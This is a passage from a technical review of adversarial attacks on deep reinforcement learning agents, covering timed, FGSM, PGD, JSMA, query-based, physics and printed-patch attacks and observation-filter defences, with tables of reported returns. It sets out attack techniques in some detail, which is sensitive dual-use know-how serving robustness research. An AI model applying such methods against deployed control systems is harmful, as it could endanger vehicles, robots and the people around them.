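The four robots differ in ways that fit the counts. One badly timed torque can end Hopper's episode, while Walker2d has a second leg to catch itself. A fall does not end HalfCheetah's episode, so the attacker has to leave the robot in a position where it keeps losing reward. Even five wrong actions are very few in an episode of 1,000 steps. Sun and colleagues do not set a common level of damage that counts as success, so a difference of one or two steps between robots may not mean much.

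The number of frames an attack must alter also depends on the victim agent. When Qu and colleagues changed a single pixel per attacked frame in Breakout, attacking six frames per game was enough to ruin the DQN agent's score, but a large drop in the PPO agent's score took 27. The PPO agent may have been harder to fool, since the search for an effective pixel can fail on a given frame. Alternatively, the entropy rule, which selects different frames for different agents, may have selected frames where an attack did little harm.

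### Why the timed attack struck on the straights

The largest difference in the table, 80 steps against one, comes from tests on a separate victim. The main TORCS driver was a DDPG agent with continuous steering, which the timed attack cannot handle, so for the comparison Sun and colleagues trained an A3C driver that chose among seven steering settings. The 80-step figure therefore does not apply to the DDPG driver. Coarse steering may also affect both the driver's preferences and the harm that one wrong setting can do.

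On this driver, the critical point attack tended to strike on the approach to a corner, where the car was unstable (steps 105 to 135 of the drive shown), while the timed attack tended to strike on a straight (steps 65 to 95). Sun and colleagues explain that the driver can earn more reward on a straight, so it has a stronger preference there even though a mistake is less dangerous.

The reward they used makes this plausible:

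$$r_t=v_t\cos\alpha_t-v_t\,d_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the speed, $\alpha_t$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d_t$ is the distance from the centre. On a straight, a fast car gets the most reward by pointing straight ahead, so the best action is obvious, but the car has room to recover if it briefly steers the wrong way. In a corner, several steering settings may work about equally well, but a badly wrong one takes the car off the track.

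The preference gap cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures how concentrated the driver's choices are, not how much return the worst choice would lose. Suppose the driver gives its favourite setting a probability of 0.95 on a straight, but in a corner gives about 0.45 to each of two neighbouring settings. If the least preferred setting has a probability near zero in both places, the gap is about 0.95 on the straight and 0.45 in the corner. Full lock in the wrong direction could still lose far more return in the corner.

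However, timing is only part of the difference between 80 steps and one. The timed attack always forces the agent's least preferred action, while the critical point attack chooses an action based on its predictions. Sun and colleagues did not test an attack that used the timed attack's moments with the critical point attack's actions, which would separate the effect of timing from the effect of the chosen action.

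Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, checked the preference gap against a direct measurement. They ran a game up to step $t$, replaced the agent's next $n$ actions with random ones, and let the agent play on. After repeating this many times, they compared the average return with the return without interference:

$$C(t,n)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{normal actions}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid n\text{ random actions from step }t]$$

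They collected 1,000 such measurements for each of four agents, two playing Pong and two playing the shooting game Beamrider. They measured preference as the difference between the largest and smallest log-probabilities for the A3C agents, and as the difference in Q-values for the agents trained with APE-X, a version of DQN.

The relationship between the gap and a step's importance was weak and noisy. In Beamrider, taking up to four random actions did almost no harm at many steps with a very large gap. In Pong, some steps with mid-range gaps were more important than the A3C agent's gap indicated. An attacker who uses the gap to choose steps would therefore waste some strikes and miss other opportunities. Earlier tests attacked only steps with large gaps, so they tended to reveal only the wasted strikes.

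The gap is still a better guide than chance. Just before the agent was destroyed in Beamrider, the gap was among its largest 5% in 47% of cases for the A3C agent and 22% for the APE-X agent. Grushin and colleagues use random actions, some of which match what the agent would have done anyway, so their measurements understate the harm a deliberate attacker could do at the same step. Their experiments cover only Atari, so they support Sun and colleagues' explanation for TORCS only indirectly.

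### Forced actions and altered observations on the road

Counts based on forced actions are little evidence of how many strikes an attacker needs when its perturbations are limited. Fan and colleagues tested both kinds of attack in the left-turn experiments in *Less is More*. When the attacker replaced the driver's acceleration directly, it needed an average of 1.6 to 3.9 strikes per drive, depending on the driver. When it had to induce the acceleration through PGD, with a limit on the perturbation, it needed 2.1 to 3.4 and caused collisions nearly as often.

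Fooling the network was therefore hardly an obstacle in this task, and the number of strikes mostly reflects how much harm a wrong acceleration does. The clearest exception was the PPO driver, for which the average rose from 1.6 strikes with forced actions to 2.7 with altered observations. Attacks on the SAC driver needed slightly fewer strikes with altered observations than with forced actions. Forcing actions cannot really be harder than altering observations, so at least one of the attackers must have missed a better strategy.

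Drives lasted at most 30 steps, so three strikes cover about 10% of a full drive, a much larger share than one step out of 400 in TORCS. These shares can't be used to compare how fragile the two drivers are, because the left-turn driver can collide only if another vehicle is in its path, while the TORCS driver can leave the track by itself.

When the attacker was allowed up to five strikes, it made the driver trained by FNI-RL collide in 86% of drives. Raising the limit to ten increased this to 94%, although the attacker still used about three strikes on average. Fan and colleagues explain that a change to the observation sometimes fails to produce the desired acceleration, and spare strikes let the attacker try again.

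A strict limit on the number of attacks also makes the attacker harder to train. After its last attack, its actions can't affect the rest of the drive, so those steps add useless examples to its training data. Fan and colleagues therefore end the training episode at that point. They also include in the attacker's input the number of attacks remaining and what the driver would do without interference.

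In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) record successful attacks in several traffic scenarios and train a network to imitate them. They then train a new attacker by reinforcement learning and penalise it for departing from the imitated behaviour, reducing the penalty as the attacker improves. They report higher collision rates and more stable training than with earlier attacks under the same kind of limit. An attacker trained from scratch may therefore use more strikes than the task requires, and the same could be true of the antagonists that Sun and colleagues trained on the robots.

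Some newer tests limit how often attacks occur without targeting critical steps. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control agents that use a learned model of their environment, includes attacks on every $n$th frame. These agents carry memory from one step to the next, so a false observation can continue to affect their decisions after the attack stops. The harm from one attack may therefore depend on how long the false information stays in memory, as well as on the damage done by the immediate action.

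## One set of attacks on five tasks: Pong, Enduro, HalfCheetah, Hopper and TORCS

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) ran the same attacks on five tasks: Pong, Enduro, HalfCheetah, Hopper and TORCS. Enduro is an Atari racing game in which the player scores by overtaking cars. Most comparisons between games, robots and driving instead combine results from separate studies that used different attacks.

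The attacks target DQN agents in Pong, Enduro and TORCS, and DDPG agents in HalfCheetah and Hopper. The DQN agents take images as input and choose from a list of actions, which in TORCS consists of nine combinations of steering, acceleration and braking. The DDPG agents control their robots with continuous torques. All observation values range from 0 to 1, and each attack budget limits the largest change to any input value.

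### The same FGSM attack on each task

The table shows the returns under white-box FGSM. The normalised drop uses zero as the floor, except in Pong.

| Task | Budgets | Clean return | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 / 0.01 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 | at least 74% / 74% |
| Enduro | 0.005 / 0.01 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 95% / 95% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 / 0.01 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 980 | 58% / 88% |
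| Hopper | 0.005 / 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,687 | 44% / 45% |
| TORCS | 0.05 / 0.10 | 571.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 99% / 99% |

Pan and colleagues label these returns as totals for the first 500 frames. The label is probably wrong for the robots, because in an appendix they list the same clean returns for whole episodes of 1,000 steps.

The 500-frame limit makes the Pong result look milder than it is. Without an attack, the agent won by 21 points in 1,654 steps, or one point every 79 steps, which fits its score of 6 in 500 frames. Under attack, it lost a point about every 36 steps, so it probably missed nearly every ball. Its score fell by 74% of the largest possible drop if the lowest possible score is −21, but by 100% if the lowest score possible in 500 frames is −14.

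The attacker had ten times the budget against the TORCS driver, which may be why that driver looks like the most fragile victim in the table. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of about 13 grey levels, compared with just over one at 0.005. In an earlier version of the paper, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) write that they set the budgets for Enduro and TORCS according to the complexity of each environment. FGSM already removed 99% of the TORCS driver's return at 0.05, so the results don't show how much the driver would lose at 0.005.

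The algorithm also varies with the task. The three DQN agents failed almost completely, while the two DDPG agents held up better at the smaller budget. But the DQN agents also see images and choose from a fixed list of actions, so the gap could come from the algorithm, the number of inputs or the type of action. The TORCS driver is more like the Pong agent than like a driver that steers continuously from a few sensor readings.

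A return near zero in TORCS doesn't show whether the car stopped or crashed. The 2019 version also tests a learned adversary, which Xiao and colleagues report lowered the return further than FGSM did. They split the reward into progress and collisions, and found that the learned adversary caused many more crashes.

### When a substitute works better than the victim's own network

Pan and colleagues also computed FGSM changes on a substitute agent and applied them to the victim. Using a substitute usually weakens an attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons: the substitute's gradients don't match how the victim makes decisions, and the changes fit the substitute too closely.

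In four of the five tasks, the transferred attack was no stronger than white-box FGSM, as expected. On HalfCheetah at 0.005, however, it cut the return to 2,150, compared with 3,448 for white-box FGSM. At 0.01, white-box FGSM was slightly stronger, cutting the return to 980, compared with 1,022 for the transferred attack.

The white-box attack on HalfCheetah was therefore not the worst possible at 0.005. FGSM optimizes only for the current step, so a less accurate gradient can happen to cause a more harmful action. Chance may also explain part of the gap, but Pan and colleagues give no standard deviations for the returns.

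### Why Hopper's return stops falling

Doubling the budget cut HalfCheetah's return by another 2,468 points but Hopper's by only 16. Every observation attack in the published comparison left Hopper's return between 1,687 and 1,844 points. Pan and colleagues do not explain this plateau.

The attacked robot may slow down without falling. Hopper's bonus for staying upright is normally one point per step, so a robot that stood still for a full episode would earn about 1,000 points. If the attacked robot stayed up throughout, it earned roughly 700 to 850 points by moving forward, compared with about 2,060 without an attack. With 1,000 points as the floor, the normalised drop under white-box FGSM would be about 66% instead of 44%.

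Alternatively, the robot may have hopped at its usual speed and fallen after 550 to 600 steps. The paper does not report the length of the attacked episodes, which would distinguish these explanations. A third possibility is that the attack with the smaller budget already pushes the torques to their limits, so a larger change to the observation has little further effect.

PA-AD left an ordinary PPO agent on Hopper with 160 points, so the plateau is not a limit of the robot itself, although PA-AD attacked a different victim with a different budget.

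### Estimating the gradient with queries

An attacker without the victim's parameters can still estimate its gradient by trying small changes and observing the output. Pan and colleagues imagine an attacker who has bought a product containing the agent, or who can use it through an online service. To find out how input $i$ affects a loss $L$, the attacker raises and lowers that input by a small amount $\delta$:

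$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+\delta e_i)-L(x-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 for input $i$ and 0 for all others. This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per input, or $84\times84\times2=14{,}112$ for an 84 × 84-pixel image. The attacker changes the image to reduce the loss, which measures how far the victim is from choosing the action with the lowest Q-value.

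The count of 14,112 queries is based on one input per pixel position. However, the TORCS network receives 12 values for each position, and estimating each one separately would take 169,344 queries. Pan and colleagues do not explain how they combined these values.

To save queries, the attacker uses adaptive sampling. It first estimates the gradient at a few random pixels. Wherever the gradient's absolute value is at least a threshold $\theta$, the attacker also tests the neighbouring pixels, then the neighbours of any new pixels that reach the threshold, and so on. This works better than random sampling if large gradients occur close together, as they do when the victim responds mainly to certain parts of the image.

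Pan and colleagues also bound the total error of the estimate. If the search finds all $S$ inputs whose gradients reach the threshold, out of $d$ inputs in total, then

$$\lVert\nabla\hat L-\nabla L\rVert_1\le S\,C\,\delta^2+(d-S)\,\theta .$$

$C$ depends on how sharply the loss curves. The first term is the error from using a finite step $\delta$, and the second is the error from treating the skipped gradients as zero. The bound assumes that the search misses no large gradient, which a search that starts from a few random pixels cannot guarantee.

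The table shows the returns in TORCS for different numbers of search rounds. In the last two columns, the attacker computes one perturbation and reuses it, as the next subsection explains.

| Search rounds | Queries per image | New change each frame, 0.05 | New change each frame, 0.10 | Reused change, 0.05 | Reused change, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,230 | 220.6 | 22.3 | 492.2 | 433.2 |
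| 20 | about 2,030 | 89.8 | 23.6 | 483.0 | 391.2 |
| 40 | about 3,530 | 43.2 | 18.9 | 334.4 | 136.7 |
| 100 | about 6,000 | not given | not given | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| All pixels | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 | 30.3 | 22.6 |

With 10 rounds, the attacker tests fewer than 9% of the pixel positions. The attack still removed 96% of the return at a budget of 0.10 and 61% at 0.05, so a larger budget can partly make up for a poor estimate of the gradient.

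Query-based attacks remain slow if the attacker needs a new gradient estimate for every frame. Estimating every pixel's gradient for 500 frames takes about seven million queries. *SEBA* (2025) is an attempt at a more efficient black-box attack on agents that take images as input.

The query-based attack needs few queries on the robots: 22 for Hopper's 11 inputs and 34 for HalfCheetah's 17. With so few inputs, the attacker can estimate every gradient directly, so poor estimates are unlikely to explain why HalfCheetah still scored 6,174 points under this attack at 0.005, compared with 3,448 under white-box FGSM. The two attacks may have pushed the agent toward different actions, since the query-based attack targets the action with the lowest Q-value. A DDPG actor outputs torques but no Q-values, and Pan and colleagues don't explain how an attacker who can only query the actor would find that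 action.

### Reusing one perturbation on all later frames

The attacker can spread the cost over a whole episode by computing a single perturbation. Pan and colleagues record the first $k$ frames, average their gradients and apply the resulting change to every frame after that. With FGSM, the change is

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_xJ(x_i)\Big).$$

Pan and colleagues' reused perturbation resembles the masks that Tekgul and colleagues prepared before a game, but the attacker prepares it during the episode under attack. *CIVA* (2026) describes a more thorough method, which starts from zero and improves one perturbation through repeated small gradient steps on a stored set of observations, keeping it within the budget. Pan and colleagues compute theirs from a single average, so their results may understate what one reused perturbation can do.

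In TORCS, averaging white-box gradients over the first 10 frames reduced the return to 8.6 at budgets of both 0.05 and 0.10. With 60 frames, the return was 22.6 at 0.05 and 17.9 at 0.10. The car earned reward undisturbed while the attacker was recording, so the higher returns with 60 frames do not necessarily mean that the attack was weaker.

Random noise did not harm the driver in TORCS. Xiao and colleagues drew one pattern of uniform noise and added it to every frame after the recording period. The driver scored between 582 and 604, slightly more than the 571 it scored without an attack. The direction of the change to the frames clearly matters in this task, although uniform noise is also smaller on average than an FGSM step with the same limit.

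Pan and colleagues published no comparison with random noise for the other four tasks. This matters most for the robots, because Sun and colleagues found that noise alone can considerably harm an ordinary Hopper agent. Pan and colleagues' results therefore can't show how much of Hopper's 44% drop depends on the gradient.

### Choosing frames for the reused perturbation

Pan and colleagues further reduce the number of queries by using only the 20% of recorded frames with the largest variance in Q-values, where they expect a wrong action to harm the victim's performance more.

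In TORCS at 0.05, a perturbation made from 12 high-variance frames out of the first 60 cut the return to 30.3, while one made from the 12 lowest-variance frames left it at 302.5. When the attacker chose from only the first 10 frames, the return was 400.8 with two high-variance frames and 571.6 with two low-variance frames, so two frames were too few in either case.

However, selecting frames takes more queries than using the first 10. When every pixel is tested, the first 10 frames take 141,120 queries for a return of 9.4, while 12 selected frames take 169,344 for a return of 30.3. Combining frame selection with adaptive sampling reduces the number of queries to about 71,000 at 0.05, for a return of 28.7. An attacker would still have to make those queries while the first 60 frames were passing, or delay the attack.

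Pan and colleagues offer a proof that attacking a frame whose Q-values have a larger variance lowers the expected return more. The proof also assumes that this frame's Q-values have the larger range, which does not follow from their variance. For example, the Q-values (4, 4, −4, −4) have a larger variance than (5, 0, 0, −5), but choosing the worst action instead of the best lowers the expected return by 8 in the first case and 10 in the second. The proof covers only the harm from attacking that one frame. The evidence that a perturbation computed from the frame also works well on later ones comes from the TORCS experiment.

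### How reuse compares across the five tasks

To compare the tasks, Pan and colleagues computed the reused perturbation from 12 high-variance frames with 100 rounds of adaptive sampling. The table also gives the returns for transferred FGSM and for the full query-based attack on every frame.

| Task | Budget | Transferred FGSM | Full query-based attack | Reused perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
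| Pong | 0.005 | −14.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 |
| | 0.01 | −14.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| | 0.01 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 2,150 | 6,174 | 8,264 |
| | 0.01 | 1,022 | 1,274 | 1,498 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 1,737 | 1,731 | 1,844 |
| | 0.01 | 1,694 | 1,711 | 1,719 |
| TORCS | 0.05 | 45.2 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| | 0.10 | 18.6 | 14.9 | 28.2 |

The reused perturbation removed 95% of the TORCS driver's return. In Enduro it removed 37%, and 74% when the budget was doubled. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two driving tasks to their unequal budgets, and the Enduro results fit that explanation.

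In Pong, the reused perturbation did less harm than a new perturbation for each frame, but the 60 undisturbed frames at the start probably account for about half of the difference. Xiao and colleagues report that recording 10 frames was enough for a strong attack in Pong, while in Enduro 160 frames worked better than 10 or 60.

HalfCheetah lost nothing at a budget of 0.005 and 82% at 0.01. It may have resisted the smaller budget because its joints move in a repeating cycle, so gradients from different parts of a stride would partly cancel when the attacker averages them, whereas the road in a driving image stays in roughly the same place. This explanation is speculative, and the cycle alone cannot explain the results, because Hopper also moves in a cycle and lost 40% at 0.005.

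### Changing mass and friction

Pan and colleagues also attacked the agents by changing the physics instead of the observations. For the robots, the attacker adjusts the mass and inertia of the body parts, which gives 32 numbers for HalfCheetah and 20 for Hopper. In TORCS, the attacker adjusts 10 numbers that set the friction and bumps of the road. The attacker can change these values by up to 10%.

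The aim is to bring the victim to a chosen state $s'_t$ at step $t$, for instance with Hopper overturned or the car off the road. The attacker looks for dynamics $M'$ that minimise the distance to that state:

$$M'=\arg\min_M\big\lVert s'_t-\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid\pi,M]\big\rVert$$

The attacker cannot compute a gradient through the simulator, so Pan and colleagues train a DDPG agent to propose changes to the dynamics. After each proposal, they run the victim under the new dynamics and give the attacker a reward of one divided by the remaining distance. The table compares this search with random proposals under the same limit.

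| Task | Distance to target, random search | Distance to target, learned search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7.91 | 5.76 | 27% |
| Hopper | 1.89 | 0.0017 | 99.9% |
| TORCS | 25.02 | 22.75 | 9% |

The learned search steered Hopper almost exactly to the target but barely improved on random search in TORCS. Distances to the target can't be compared between tasks because the states contain different quantities. Pan and colleagues don't report the distance under normal dynamics, so it is unclear how far the changes moved each victim.

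The target for each task was the final state of a run under abnormal dynamics. If those dynamics were within the 10% limit, some setting reaches the target and the TORCS attacker failed to find it. The effort of searching may be one reason, since the attacker must edit and recompile the simulator's files for each new road.

Pan and colleagues consider these attacks more realistic than observation attacks because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent's software. They write that the victim tends to fail when road conditions change, but they report only distances to the target, not returns or crash rates. Their search requires many trial runs with the victim, so the attacker needs a copy of the agent and a good simulator before changing any real road.

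### A printed patch in front of a toy robot

The last experiment uses a real Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera. Pan and colleagues trained a DQN agent to drive it around an enclosed area. The robot can go forward, turn left or turn right. It earns 3 points for moving forward and loses 10 for a collision.

The attacker wants the robot to take the action $a'$ that the victim rates lowest for the original camera image $I$. As with the printed road patches, the attacker looks for one altered image $I'$ that works under many variations:

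$$\min_{I'}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{CE}\Big(\pi\big(T_j(I\odot(1-K_i)+I'\odot K_i)\big),\,a'\Big)$$

$K_i$ is a random rectangle that selects the part of the altered image the robot sees, $T_j$ randomly changes the contrast, brightness and rotation, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. Pan and colleagues printed the finished image, cut out a random piece and placed it in the robot's view. They tested five positions and 50 viewing angles from −60° to 60°.

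| Access to the victim | Front | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 55% | 33% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| Queries only | 50% | 29% | 31% | 33% | 38% |

The patch worked best directly in front of the robot. An attacker limited to queries did only 4 to 10 percentage points worse than one with white-box access.

Pan and colleagues report no test with a blank sheet or a random print, so some of these successes may come from putting an unfamiliar object in front of the robot. If the sheet only made the agent choose at random among its three actions, the agent would pick the target action a third of the time, which is close to several of the success rates for the side positions. The rates of 50% and 55% are harder to explain this way. Pan and colleagues also do not report how many attacks led to a collision, and a robot that makes one wrong turn may still correct itself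 at the next step.

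## The same attacks on LunarLander and highway driving

Pan and colleagues gave their attacker ten times the budget in TORCS that it had in Pong, so their results can't show which agent was more fragile. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan and colleagues used the same list of budgets on two tasks and trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on both. In LunarLander, the agent has to land a small spacecraft on a pad and observes eight numbers, such as the craft's position, speed and tilt. In highway-v0, the agent observes 25 numbers, five for each of five vehicles. The DQN and PPO agents choose from a list of actions, while the SAC agents control versions with continuous actions.

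The attacks hurt two of the three LunarLander agents and hardly affected the three driving agents. Mohan and colleagues conclude that highway-v0 is largely robust to attack, but this is doubtful because one of the driving agents probably ignores its observations and another seems to have driven badly from the start.

### The attacks and the score

Besides FGSM and PGD, the benchmark includes JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives $\partial f_k/\partial x_i$, which give the effect of a small change in input $x_i$ on the network's output $f_k$. JSMA uses these derivatives to rank the inputs by influence and changes only the top few, here two per iteration. It resembles the attacks that changed a few pixels in Atari.

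The budgets are 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. At each budget, Mohan and colleagues ran 40 episodes with each of three random seeds. They then reduced the five average returns to one score, the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the same agent without an attack or a defence:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\int_0^{0.05}R(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{0.05\,R_{\text{clean}}}$$

A score of 1 means that, on average, the attack did not reduce the agent's return. If straight lines join the five points, the budgets, from smallest to largest, count for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of the score. Very different curves can therefore have the same score. An agent gets 0.793 whether it loses 22% of its return at every budget above zero or loses nothing up to 0.025 and 83% at 0.05.

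The score also shares a weakness with percentage falls in return, because it compares returns with zero instead of a return floor. LunarLander returns can be negative, and so can the scores.

### Results without a defence

| Task | Agent | Best average return in training | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| | PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
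| | SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| highway-v0 | DQN | 19.1 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| | PPO | 28.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | SAC | 163.5 | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

The training figures are averages over each agent's best 200 consecutive episodes. Mohan and colleagues give no standard deviations for the scores, so differences of one or two hundredths may be due to chance.

FGSM hurt both DQN agents more than PGD did. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to change the LunarLander agent's decision. PGD's small steps, each a tenth of the budget, may also explain the result because they can leave part of the budget unused. When Mohan and colleagues tested path predictors on an Audi Q8, they used ten PGD steps of $\epsilon/5$. PGD then raised the error in the predicted end point by up to about 8 metres, compared with 1.8 to 2.9 metres for FGSM. The models and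 loss differed from those in the DQN tests, so the comparison only makes step size a plausible explanation.

The SAC agent in LunarLander had the opposite result, losing 41% under PGD and only 3% under FGSM. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the smooth policies of actor-critic agents, which let an attack improve over several steps. But FGSM may have failed here. One of the benchmark's defences adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input, and this lowered the agent's score under FGSM from 0.967 to 0.827. That drop is four times as large as the one FGSM caused, even though the noise has a typical $\ell_2$ length of 0.028 over eight inputs, close to the attack's average budget of 0.025.

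The loss may be the cause. If the attack maximises the change in action, the gradient is zero at the clean observation, so FGSM has no useful direction. PGD avoids this only if it starts from a random point, which is optional in *RoAd-RL*. This is a guess, because Mohan and colleagues don't state which loss they used for SAC or whether PGD started at random.

On LunarLander, JSMA was the weakest attack against the DQN agent, but it did more damage to the SAC agent than FGSM did. The paper still calls JSMA the weakest attack on LunarLander and attributes this to its changing only two of the eight inputs.

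The PPO agent in LunarLander played hardly better than at random and scored higher under attack. Its scores mean little because each is a return divided by the agent's clean return, which was probably far below the 122.5 it reached in training. With a defence that clips unusual inputs, the agent scored −16.6 under FGSM. If its clean return in the test had been 122.5, that score would mean an average of about −2,030 points. By the same calculation, the DQN and SAC agents averaged about −120 and −250 with this defence. Dividing by a small clean return can turn a gain of a few points into a score of 1.47.

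### Two budgets with the same number

The same $\epsilon$ allowed larger changes against DQN and PPO than against SAC, because the limit was in $\ell_\infty$ for DQN and PPO and in $\ell_2$ for SAC. In highway-v0, the largest budget allowed a change with an $\ell_2$ length of $0.05\times\sqrt{25}=0.25$ against the DQN driver and 0.05 against the SAC driver. Spread evenly over the 25 numbers, a length of 0.05 changes each by 0.01. The largest budget against SAC therefore matches a budget of 0.01 against DQN, and 65% of the DQN score comes from budgets above 0.01.

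The gap is smaller if a policy depends on only a few inputs. With weights $w$, the linear estimate of the effect is $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ under the $\ell_2$ limit. These estimates are equal when only one weight is nonzero, and the $\ell_\infty$ estimate is five times the $\ell_2$ estimate when all 25 weights have the same nonzero magnitude.

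In LunarLander, the same calculation gives lengths of 0.141 for DQN and 0.05 for SAC. PGD still did far more damage to SAC, which would probably have looked even more fragile at equal budgets.

JSMA may be an exception to the $\ell_2$ rule, because Mohan and colleagues list it with only an $\ell_\infty$ limit in the published package. If the benchmark used that version, JSMA could change two inputs by the full $\epsilon$ each. That change has an $\ell_2$ length of $1.41\epsilon$, more than FGSM or PGD could use against SAC. This may partly explain why JSMA beat FGSM on the SAC lander.

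### Defences that did more harm than the attacks

All the defences in *RoAd-RL* filter the observation before the agent receives it, without retraining the agent. For each LunarLander agent, the table below gives scores under FGSM or PGD, whichever hurt that agent more. Scores for the matching driving agent are under the same attack.

| Filter | LunarLander DQN, FGSM | LunarLander SAC, PGD | Highway DQN, FGSM | Highway SAC, PGD |
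|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.590 | 0.969 | 1.004 |
| Average of the last 3 observations | 0.805 | 0.752 | 0.964 | 0.530 |
| Median of the last 5 observations | 0.794 | 0.656 | 0.953 | 0.546 |
| Added random noise | 0.728 | 0.556 | 0.965 | 1.003 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.547 | 0.346 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Clipping unusual values | −0.453 | −0.846 | 0.983 | 0.302 |
| Replacing suspicious observations | −2.018 | −0.634 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

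The last filter, which Mohan and colleagues call an adversarial detector, flags observations that differ unusually from recent ones and passes on the latest unflagged observation instead. With it, the LunarLander DQN agent scored −2.018, −2.019 and −2.027 under the three attacks. These scores are so similar that the filter itself must be causing nearly all the damage. A landing spacecraft's height and speed change quickly, so the detector may flag normal flight as an attack and leave the agent steering by an old observation.

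Rounding can also change an observation more than the attacker is allowed to. Four bits give 16 levels. If these span −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are 0.133 apart, so rounding can move a number by up to 0.067, while the attacker's largest budget is 0.05. Mohan and colleagues suggest that rounding suits images better than short lists of numbers.

Averaging recent observations worked best in LunarLander. It raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, recovering 40% of the score lost to the attack. Mohan and colleagues report this as 27%, which is the increase relative to the attacked score. For the DQN agent, averaging added only about 0.01 to 0.02 under FGSM and PGD, and it lowered the score under JSMA from 0.920 to 0.885.

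This kind of smoothing roughly halved the return of the SAC driver, which the attacks had not harmed, although the abstract of *RoAd-RL* says that it consistently performs well. An average of three observations lags behind the current positions of the car and the traffic, which should matter most to a driver that steers continuously. The DQN driver only issues commands such as "change lane" or "slow down", and the simulator's controller does the steering, which may be why no filter reduced its return by more than 9%.

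The published results omit the benchmark's runs of every filter without an attack, which would have shown directly how much each defence alone reduces an agent's performance. They also omit a seventh filter, which clips inputs to their normal range. Repeating the tests may be difficult too, because the documentation for version 0.0.2 of the package does not list the detector.

### A driver that may not be looking

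The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 published combinations of attack and filter, including those with the two filters that ruined the SAC driver's performance. An average change of about 0.014 points per drive would have altered the third decimal. Even a robust driver would react a little when a filter clips or freezes its view of the traffic, so the simplest explanation is that the PPO driver takes the same action whatever it observes.

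The simulator's reward makes a particular action likely. According to the code published by Farama, the foundation that maintains the simulator, a car on the road earns at each step

$$r_t=\frac{1+0.4\,v_t+0.1\,l_t-c_t}{1.5}.$$

Here $v_t$ rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, $l_t$ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost, and $c_t$ is 1 if the car crashes, which ends the drive. According to Farama's *Highway* page, a drive lasts up to 40 seconds by default, with one decision per second, so the return cannot exceed 40.

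A car that always chooses "slower" and stays in its starting lane earns almost nothing for speed. If the starting lane is random, it earns an average of 0.05 per step for its lane. Its reward is then $1.05/1.5=0.7$ per step, or 28 points for a drive without a crash. The PPO agent's best training average was almost the same, at 28.1.

This is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof, because Mohan and colleagues don't give the simulator's settings, and some other mixture of speed and crashes could also average 28.1. They don't comment on the row of identical scores. If the driver only brakes, no observation attack could affect it, and its perfect score doesn't show whether highway driving is robust.

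The DQN driver did worse in training than this braking car would. Under the default rewards, its score of 19.1 points corresponds to between 19 and 29 steps, so many of its drives must have ended in a crash before the 40 seconds were up. The finished agent may drive better, because training includes some random exploratory actions. Still, an attack can't lower the score as much when the driver already crashes often.

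The remaining agent, the SAC driver, clearly uses its observations, since averaging or clipping them cut its return by at least half. Its scores of 1.002 to 1.004 are the best evidence of robustness in the benchmark, though only for changes with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 0.05. The simulator's settings for this agent must have differed from the defaults, because it earned 163.5 points and the default maximum is 40. More frequent decisions could explain this, since a drive with five decisions per second could earn up to 200 points.

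*RoAd-RL* can also measure safety violations and how often episodes end early, but Mohan and colleagues report neither for highway-v0, so we don't know how often the three drivers crashed with or without an attack. By default, a drive ends at the first crash, so an attack that causes many more crashes should lower the return.

### Highway studies that count crashes

An earlier paper from the same group, *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025), reached nearly the opposite result. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues trained a DQN driver for 6,000 episodes in the same simulator, attacked it with FGSM, and tested it on a highway and on a road where traffic merges, with 100 drives for each condition.

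| Condition | Highway: return | Highway: collision rate | Merging: return | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, one filter | 6.57 to 7.15 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 7.83 to 8.07 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, average of three filters | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

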